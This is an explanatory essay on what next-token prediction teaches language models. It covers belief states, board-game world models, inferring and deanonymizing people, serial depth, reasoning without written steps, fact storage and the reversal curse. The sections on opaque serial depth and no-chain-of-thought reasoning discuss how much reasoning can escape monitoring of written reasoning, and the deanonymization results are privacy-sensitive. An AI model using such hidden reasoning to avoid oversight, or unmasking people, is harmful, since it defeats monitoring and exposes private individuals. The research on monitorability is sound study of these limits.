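A predictor is also more accurate if it can infer which mistakes a writer is about to make. Suppose a pupil's homework contains the line 41 − 17 = 36 because the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If a later problem is 52 − 38, a predictor that can only subtract correctly will predict 14, but this pupil will probably write 26.

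The pupil needs only one faulty rule to make the mistake. To predict it along with other children's homework, a model needs abilities that a good teacher has and the pupil lacks: it must know the correct rule and the faulty rules that children commonly use, and be able to tell from an answer or two which one a child is following.

Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and takes it much further. He imagines somebody who, when told to make up random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A sufficiently powerful mind might hear the first three words, read everything the speaker had ever posted on social media, and give "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on the word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 for a predictor that gave it one chance in a million. Yudkowsky didn't think GPTs were anywhere near this level. He was arguing that identifying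 a speaker so exactly takes much harder mental work than saying "mongo".

Kulveit answered by separating systematic errors from random ones. He thought the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it, so a system that predicts the pupil's homework would contain the pupil's faulty rule. He thought random errors were not worth the effort of predicting, and that assigning "mongo" a probability of 20% would take so much data and computation that even a superintelligence could not do it.

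Kulveit is surely right about real models. The example also assumes that the speaker's old posts contain enough information to support a probability of 20%. If the choice depended on a passing event in the speaker's brain that left no trace in the text, then nearly all the loss on "mongo" is entropy. The pupil's homework is a better example because the text contains the clue.

### Models that track hidden states

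To test whether a trained predictor tracks hidden causes, researchers need text whose causes they know. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues produced such text with hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

One of their examples is a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the reader knows the machine's position and that the next token will be 0.

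Shai and colleagues call the reader's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. They trained small transformers on sequences from two other machines without showing them the states. Then they used linear regression to look for the belief state in the network's activity, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. For a machine with three states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in the network's activity and became sharper during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states, pairing each with the wrong input, the regression found no pattern.

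The other machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. A reader of its output can be in quite different belief states and still give the next token the same probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly (*R*² = 0.31), so the network kept differences that its next-token prediction alone would lose. This makes sense even though training scores one token at a time, because a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one.

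These machines had at most five states and three kinds of token. Ordinary text depends on far more circumstances, and the number of combinations soon exceeds the size of any network. A network could save space by tracking independent circumstances separately. For three circumstances with ten possible values each, it would need about 30 probabilities instead of 1,000. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives evidence that small networks do this when several hidden machines generate their training data together.

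In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues moved from toy networks to real language models. They gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear readout recovered the correct belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

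The researchers also altered the model's activity to represent a different belief state. Its predictions shifted towards those the new belief state implied, but inserting a random one had no such effect. This is better evidence than the readout alone, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

However, Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well. Even so, the models' final predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a program that uses the last four or so letters, so much of the information inside the models didn't reach the output. A belief state also contains the next-token probabilities, and changing those may have been enough to produce the shift. Nobody has shown how the networks update their beliefs from one token to the next.

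### Board games and the worlds behind them

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so an ideal predictor has no uncertainty about it, even though a model that sees only a list of moves isn't shown the position directly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small GPT-style models on Othello, in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them between their own. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. One model trained on 20 million random games and another on about 110,000 championship games. Neither received the rules or a picture of the board.

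Both models learned to choose legal moves almost every time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still chose legal moves in those games. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that predict each square's contents from the model's activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares for the model trained on random games, compared with about 25% for an untrained model. When the researchers changed the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, the model's predicted moves tended to change to match the altered board.

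*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, showed that a simple linear probe recovers the board well if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

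A model can choose legal moves while knowing almost nothing about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each of the seven columns an equal chance will be right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

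They therefore tested whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike if both lead to the same position. They also replaced some of the model's own moves with other legal ones and checked whether it could finish the game legally. The two Othello models looked similar on the older tests but very different on the new ones:

| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
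| First-choice moves that were illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Same position treated alike | 0% | 98% |
| Games finished legally when 10% of moves were replaced | 5% | 97% |

The zero in the third row is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The test counts a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. In a championship game, the opening moves may also show how strong the players are, so even an ideal predictor might expect different moves in the same position depending on the opening. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds for being sensitive and proposes a test without them. The championship model still clearly failed in the last row, which doesn't have this problem.

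Vafa and colleagues found much the same with taxi routes in Manhattan. A model trained on the shortest routes between intersections chose legal turns almost every time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But it treated two routes to the same place alike only 10% of the time. When the researchers forced a random detour at 10% of its turns, only 8% of its routes remained valid. They also reconstructed a map from the routes of another model, trained on random walks. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets.

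People rarely write at random, so ordinary text is more like championship games and sensible taxi routes than random play. The models trained on random sequences also had far more data, so it is hard to tell whether the randomness or the extra data explains their results. But a model trained on slightly varied shortest routes had ten times as many examples as the shortest-route model and was no better at recognising when two routes led to the same place.

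A perfect next-token predictor would have to get all of this right, as Vafa and colleagues prove for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. A nearly perfect one can still miss a great deal if its mistakes affect only rare sequences. Vafa, Chang and colleagues later fine-tuned an Othello model to reconstruct the board in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The model often placed discs wrongly but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. It had apparently recovered only as much of the position as it needed for its original task.

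The same study tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predicted positions were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999), then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions followed no sensible law, and the formula that best fit them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

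I think this test is slightly unfair, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path. A model given only positions has little chance of inferring that mass, and doing so would barely improve its predictions. But this doesn't explain why the model also failed to learn how force changes with distance. It evidently predicted orbits by some method that was of little use for the new task.

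### What models infer about people

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. It gave the models comments from real Reddit users and asked for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% with three guesses.

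These figures are hard to compare with chance, since a blind guess is much more likely to get someone's sex right than their city. The correct answers also came from people who had labelled the profiles by reading them, so the test can show that a model matches careful readers but not that it infers more than they do. Staab and colleagues found that neither common methods of anonymising text nor the later training meant to make models behave safely prevented the inferences.

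Linking two accounts to one person is harder, because there may be thousands of candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues compared systems built on language models with older statistical methods. When 90% of proposed matches had to be correct, the language-model systems found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. These systems also had later training and a scaffold, so learning to predict text may not account for all of the advantage.

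A more direct test is to have a model predict what people will do. Binz and colleagues described Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Then they tested it on participants whose choices it had not seen:

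| Predictor | Average loss per choice (bits) |
|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.84 |
| Psychologists' models of the particular tasks | 0.81 |
| Centaur | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning produced most of Centaur's advantage, but the first row is more relevant to what a model learns from ordinary text. Without any training on these experiments, Llama predicted people's choices nearly as well as models that psychologists had designed for the purpose.

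Critics doubt that Centaur works anything like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall a string of 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven. This also counts against Centaur as a predictor, because a good predictor of human recall would predict that people forget. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task.

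### Different causes of the same text

Some hidden causes remain uncertain even for the best predictor because they would have produced the same words. If a tenant and a landlord are equally likely to write every phrase in a post, Bayes' rule leaves prior odds of 4 to 1 unchanged, however long the post is. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Training can teach a predictor to separate two causes only if they affect the text differently.

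Causes that affect a text may still leave only faint evidence in it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, measured this by having a language model write ordinary-looking passages while a program pushed the model's internal activity in one of eight directions, switching direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small student model on the passages alone and used a linear readout of the student's activity to guess the current direction.

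The readout was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. Some of this accuracy came from familiarity with ordinary language, since a student trained on text without any pushing also did better than chance. Jerpelea also calculated that an ideal observer would be right only 76.2% of the time, even knowing how the directions changed and exactly how each one affected the writer's word probabilities. More training might bring the student closer to this figure, but no reader of the same text could do better on average.

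## Producing in seconds what took people hours

A model can produce text faster than anyone can type it, and may also need much less deliberation than the person who wrote it did. Training rewards only the second ability, because the log loss is the same whether a model takes a millisecond or a minute to compute its probabilities. Fast output comes from hardware and engineering.

### Output rate

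A 5,000-word article is about 6,700 tokens, which a model running at 100 tokens a second produces in 67 seconds. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a small coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it said could produce more than 1,000 tokens a second.

Volunteers copying sentences typed an average of about 52 words a minute in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018). People composing their own text were slower, at about 19 words a minute in *Patterns of Entry and Correction in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition Systems* (Karat, Halverson and colleagues, 1999).

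| Writer | Words per minute | Time for 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person composing | 19 | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| Person copying | 52 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Model at 100 tokens a second | about 4,500 | 67 seconds |
| Model at 1,000 tokens a second | about 45,000 | 7 seconds |

The human times leave out research and revision. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so the article's 6,700 tokens would cost about 34 cents. A fast mode gives up to twice the speed at twice the price.

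These figures make the models look faster than they are, because a model often writes many tokens that the reader never sees. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, the article takes more than four minutes at 100 tokens a second. Tasks that involve operating a computer take even longer. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

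### A fixed number of steps for each token

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days writing much of the text on the internet, while GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". A person might spend an hour on the lyrics of a rap battle, but a model gets a lower training loss if it can predict each rhyme as soon as it comes up.

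The model runs a forward pass for every token, so a long article receives a lot of computation in total, but prediction is hardest where the writer left out her working. Suppose an accountant spends an afternoon adding up a year of receipts, then writes out the receipts followed by the total. After reading the list, the model has a single forward pass to find the first digit of the total. If she had written a running subtotal after each receipt, each prediction would need only one small addition. Finished text rarely includes the drafts and calculations behind it, so training rewards any shortcut that reaches the same result in fewer steps, such as a memorised answer or a pattern that an experienced person would recognise at a glance.

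The number of steps is limited because a transformer passes numbers through a stack of layers, each of which uses the results of the layer below. A layer does a huge amount of work at once, but within a pass no result goes back down the stack. The model can use what it computed at earlier tokens, but each layer can use only the results of lower layers at those tokens. More text therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but adds hardly any steps in sequence.

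Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this limit precise. They break the computation between one readable token and the next into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that each need the result of the one before, in the shallowest arrangement of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because one can add the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on.

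Finding the shallowest arrangement is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound for a text of *T* tokens is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

At the longest text the model accepts, this gives 11,662 operations. Doubling the length adds only 20. Most of them are the internal arithmetic of multiplying large arrays, so the figure does not mean that the model can carry out thousands of steps of reasoning.

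If widely believed conjectures hold, an ordinary computer can efficiently solve some problems that no low-depth circuit can, even one that runs a great many operations in parallel. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Like the theorems on factoring, these results don't set an exact limit for a particular model.

### Answers without written reasoning

To measure what a model can do without written reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before its answer, researchers ask it to answer immediately and check that it has written nothing else. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted math problems by how long they take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take 3.5 minutes, and Greenblatt estimated that the length of problem models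 can solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* also tested models on questions that require chaining facts. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall Tesla's age at death and use it to find the element. Greenblatt chose questions for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

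| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's results are less certain because its developer provides no way to turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but thought there was a small chance that some reasoning had gone unreported.

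These results still contradict AI researcher Leo Gao's January 2023 suggestion that language models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. One of his test questions required adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

Chaining facts is harder when a model has learned them in isolation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models, including GPT-4o, that had been fine-tuned on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

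Part of the difficulty seems to be recalling each fact at the right moment. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 chained two or three facts perfectly, and chained four correctly more than 75% of the time. A model that has to rely on its parameters may find the first answer too late to look up the second. If it works out Tesla's age at death in layer 50, but the layers that store the elements come earlier, it can't use those layers again in the same pass.

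GPT-6 Astra can go noticeably further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote new questions so that no model could have seen them in training. Four of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor gave his name to a city's international airport, and each version identifies the city less directly than the one before:

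| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each model attempted each version 20 or 50 times. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

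*Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* counts steps more systematically. Its author counted only the steps a model could not skip, which were those where changing the running value afterward altered the final answer. Astra was right half the time on problems with 7.2 arithmetic steps, while the next best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, reached 4.1. Astra's lead was smaller on problems that chained facts together, where it reached 3.6 steps and Gemini reached 2.8. The author warns that language models did much of the research and that the exact figures depend on choices in the analysis, but the gap agrees with Subramani's results.

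Astra's ability looks more dramatic when measured by how long the tasks take people. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, up from 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

The exact length is doubtful because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks that it might fail. A curve fitted to the real results gave 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gave 9 minutes. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the estimate for tasks that Astra completes 80% of the time, instead of half, is about a minute and a half. The raw scores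 are firmer evidence. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra got 77%.

The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many sequential steps it takes. Subramani notes that anyone who knows the relevant facts could answer his hardest questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often fails them. By contrast, *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* includes a problem that gives 36 calculations, such as 47 × 85 − 11, and asks which result comes up most often. A person would need a long time with pencil and paper, but a model can do them all at once and then compare the results. Astra got it right on its only attempt, and none of the next 35 models did.

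Extra tokens help a model even when their content contributes nothing to the answer, because the model can use the additional positions to try more things in parallel. When researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra improved so much. One possibility is looping, in which a model sends its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs through its 22 blocks of layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-block model without the extra parameters. Looping might also solve the problem of recalling a fact too late for the early layers to use it, because those layers run again on the second pass.

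The Information, a news site, reported that Astra is looped, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist said only that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this could just mean more ordinary layers. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* names looping as the likely cause of that ability, although its tests on small looped models were too noisy to settle the question.

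Later training may account for some of this ability, but learning to predict text probably matters too. The same author found that models with a lower log loss on text tend to reason better without written steps. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if training on finished text rewards shortcuts.

### Buying more steps with more time

A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a longer chain of operations than a single pass through its layers allows. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how such a model writes each step to a scratch pad, then runs the text back through all its layers to produce the next step. If one pass allows a chain of at most *d* operations, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to about 1,000 × *d*. At 100 tokens a second, this takes ten seconds.

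With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token a model writes on its scratch pad conveys at most 16.6 bits, whereas the layers inside the model pass along thousands of numbers. But people can read the scratch pad and check the steps. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which it attributes partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

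Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole stretch of text, show how much the limit depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a bound on serial depth for one such model that makes 48 revisions. The bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can interpret the intermediate versions, but only 1.1 times if people can.

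In ordinary training, a model has no scratch pad of its own, but several research teams have tried to let a model reason while it learns to predict.

In *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote a short private thought after each token of a passage, then predicted the following tokens both with and without that thought. Training rewarded thoughts that raised the probability of the real text. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this way on ordinary web text. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense, although it had not trained on either. The thoughts helped mostly with tokens that were hard to predict. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to generate many extra tokens for every token it learns from.

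*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a published text is the compressed result of a longer thought process. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reconstruct the missing thoughts, then trained a model of about a billion parameters on the thoughts together with the text. It scored 25.4% on a competition mathematics benchmark, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. Because GPT-4o-mini is the stronger model, the small model may have gained from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge as well as from the method. But in another experiment the small model trained on thoughts it had written itself, and it kept improving over at least three rounds.

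*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason at length about what comes next before guessing, and rewards it if the guess matches the real text. On the hardest tokens in a collection of mathematics solutions, the model's accuracy was about 24%, compared with 20% for the original model's immediate predictions. This is direct evidence that some of the loss in a single pass comes from too little deliberation. However, the original model had already been trained in written reasoning, and mathematics is the kind of text where we would expect deliberation to help most.

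### Professional work and the time to check it

If models can do hours of skilled work in seconds, their output should compare well with that of professionals. GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2025, tests this on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, which includes legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing plans. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

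In the first results, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Its launch page for Astra gives other professional benchmarks but no GDPval score. The tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, so they leave out much of what most jobs involve, such as finding out what the client wants. OpenAI also helped create the test and made the GPT models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version with the same simple scaffold for every model.

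The speed depends heavily on what one counts. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals and at a far lower cost. But somebody has to check the result. Reviewing a piece of work took an expert 109 minutes on average, while doing the task from scratch took 404. If an expert reviews the model's draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is

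model's time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404

where *w* is the share of drafts that are good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and *w* was about 0.39. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported a speed more than 11 times that of the professionals, or at most 37 minutes. We can apply the same formula to it, and to an imaginary model that answers instantly and is always right:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Instant and always right |
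|---|---|---|---|
| Model's time (minutes) | 4.5 | 37 | 0 |
| Review (minutes) | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Expected time to redo bad drafts (minutes) | 246 | 118 | 0 |
| Total (minutes) | 360 | 264 | 109 |
| Speed compared with the expert alone | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |

GPT-5's 90-fold advantage therefore shrinks to about 12%. Even the imaginary model would make the work less than four times as fast, because review would take up all the remaining time. To speed the work up further, people would have to check less of the output or check it faster. The formula is pessimistic in that an expert can often repair a flawed draft without starting again, but optimistic in assuming that reviewers catch every bad draft.

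Forecasting can avoid much of this checking. A professional forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote in 2026 that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. With a 40-hour week, that is 80 times as fast, though he was estimating his working time, not measuring it. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Checking plausibly uses up less of the saved time here than it does for a legal brief, because the outcome of each question shows how good the forecast was. A company can judge the program by its record over hundreds of questions, without having an expert repeat the research behind each one.

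## Knowledge of more subjects than any one person

Hardly any human forecaster could both read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and follow Vatican newsletters, so a program that does both has an advantage besides speed. Training directly rewards this breadth because the loss is averaged over every document in the training text. Anything that helps a model predict a cardiology paper, a shipping contract or a knitting pattern lowers that average.

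Suppose the text divides evenly into 1,000 fields, and expert knowledge of a field lowers the loss on documents in that field by 0.3 bits per token. A model that masters one field lowers its average loss by 0.0003 bits per token, while a model that masters all of them lowers it by 0.3. Training therefore favors learning every field. A cardiologist has no similar reason to learn maritime law, since it would not make her better at her job and would leave her less time for cardiology.

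No one could read as much text as such a system is trained on. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for four hours a day gets through about 21 million words a year, or 1.26 billion words (roughly 1.7 billion tokens) in 60 years. Reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take nearly 9,000 such lifetimes. Much web text is repetitive or worthless, but even if only one token in a hundred were worth reading, those would take almost 90 lifetimes.

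### How models store facts

A model has to retain the facts it reads, and a transformer seems to store them mainly in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. According to research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), these layers work like a memory of keys and values. The first part of a layer compares the model's internal numbers with thousands of learned patterns, the keys. Each key that matches adds its own set of numbers, the value, to those internal numbers. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", the matching keys add values that make "Tupelo" more likely.

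A model's number of parameters limits how much knowledge it can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled datasets that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A birthday takes log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits, or a little more than four parameters. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

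At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store 810 billion bits. If its training text contains about 3 bits per token, the whole text comes to 45 trillion bits, so the model could memorise less than 2% of it. Which facts it keeps depends largely on how often they appear. Training adjusts the parameters slightly each time a fact appears, and if a fact appears only once, later training may undo that single adjustment.

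Li measured the effect of size with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, having ten times as many parameters went with about 16 more percentage points of correct answers. The gain varied a great deal with obscurity:

| Level of obscurity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points from ten times the parameters | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

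Small models can reproduce most of the easiest facts, but even the largest can reproduce few of the hardest. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's specialism and one real piece of their work if the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

Li found that scores on these questions rose by only 0.13 points a month among newer models of the same size, which is indistinguishable from zero. If they had risen as quickly as small models' reasoning has improved, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Better training can apparently teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to store an arbitrary fact such as a date.

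The size effect is partly a result of the test's design, because Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This filter doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time, though. The test also underestimates the knowledge of models that decline to answer.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

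A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it did but the question didn't elicit it. To separate these cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models passages from Wikipedia that stopped just before a fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied it in that familiar context, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it.

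GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the 2,150 facts. Without written reasoning, the strongest models still could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Facts from | Stored | Recalled, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
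| Least visited pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

This seems to contradict Li, who found that even very large models lack many obscure facts. But other websites copy and quote Wikipedia, so even its least visited pages are better represented in training text than the facts needed to answer Li's hardest questions. The passages may also have helped the models guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess.

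A reasoning model that wrote out its reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps even on one-step questions: the extra tokens allow more computation, and writing down related facts can help the model recall the right one. But if the related facts are wrong, the final answer is more likely to be wrong too. The benefit disappeared at the most obscure level of Li's test, as we would expect if reasoning can't create a fact that was never stored.

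### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on the order in which the training text gave a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. Each appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked questions in both orders:

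| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had been trained only on text that put the name before the description, prompting it with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one.

The training objective helps explain this. When a model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it predicts the title from the name, so the name becomes a key for the title. The sentence doesn't train the model to use the title as a key for the name, which it would need to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"

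In principle the model could work out the reverse with Bayes' rule:

*P*(name | description) = *P*(name) × *P*(description | name) / *P*(description)

The system has already learned *P*(description | name). But to find a name from a description, it would have to try every name it knows and compare the results, which is far too much work for one forward pass. A printed phone book has the same limitation, since it contains the owner of every number but is sorted only by name.

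Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated these facts in each order. GPT-4 could reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so it could recognize that the two statements were equivalent.

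Later work mostly supports the word-order explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models fail even when they understand how two opposite relations correspond, and that the failures largely disappear when training includes both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that more ordinary text isn't enough, because many facts are so rare that even trillions of tokens won't contain all of them in both directions. They found that training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% on reversed questions with a billion-parameter model by changing only the mix of fine-tuning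 data, even though the training facts appeared in only one direction.

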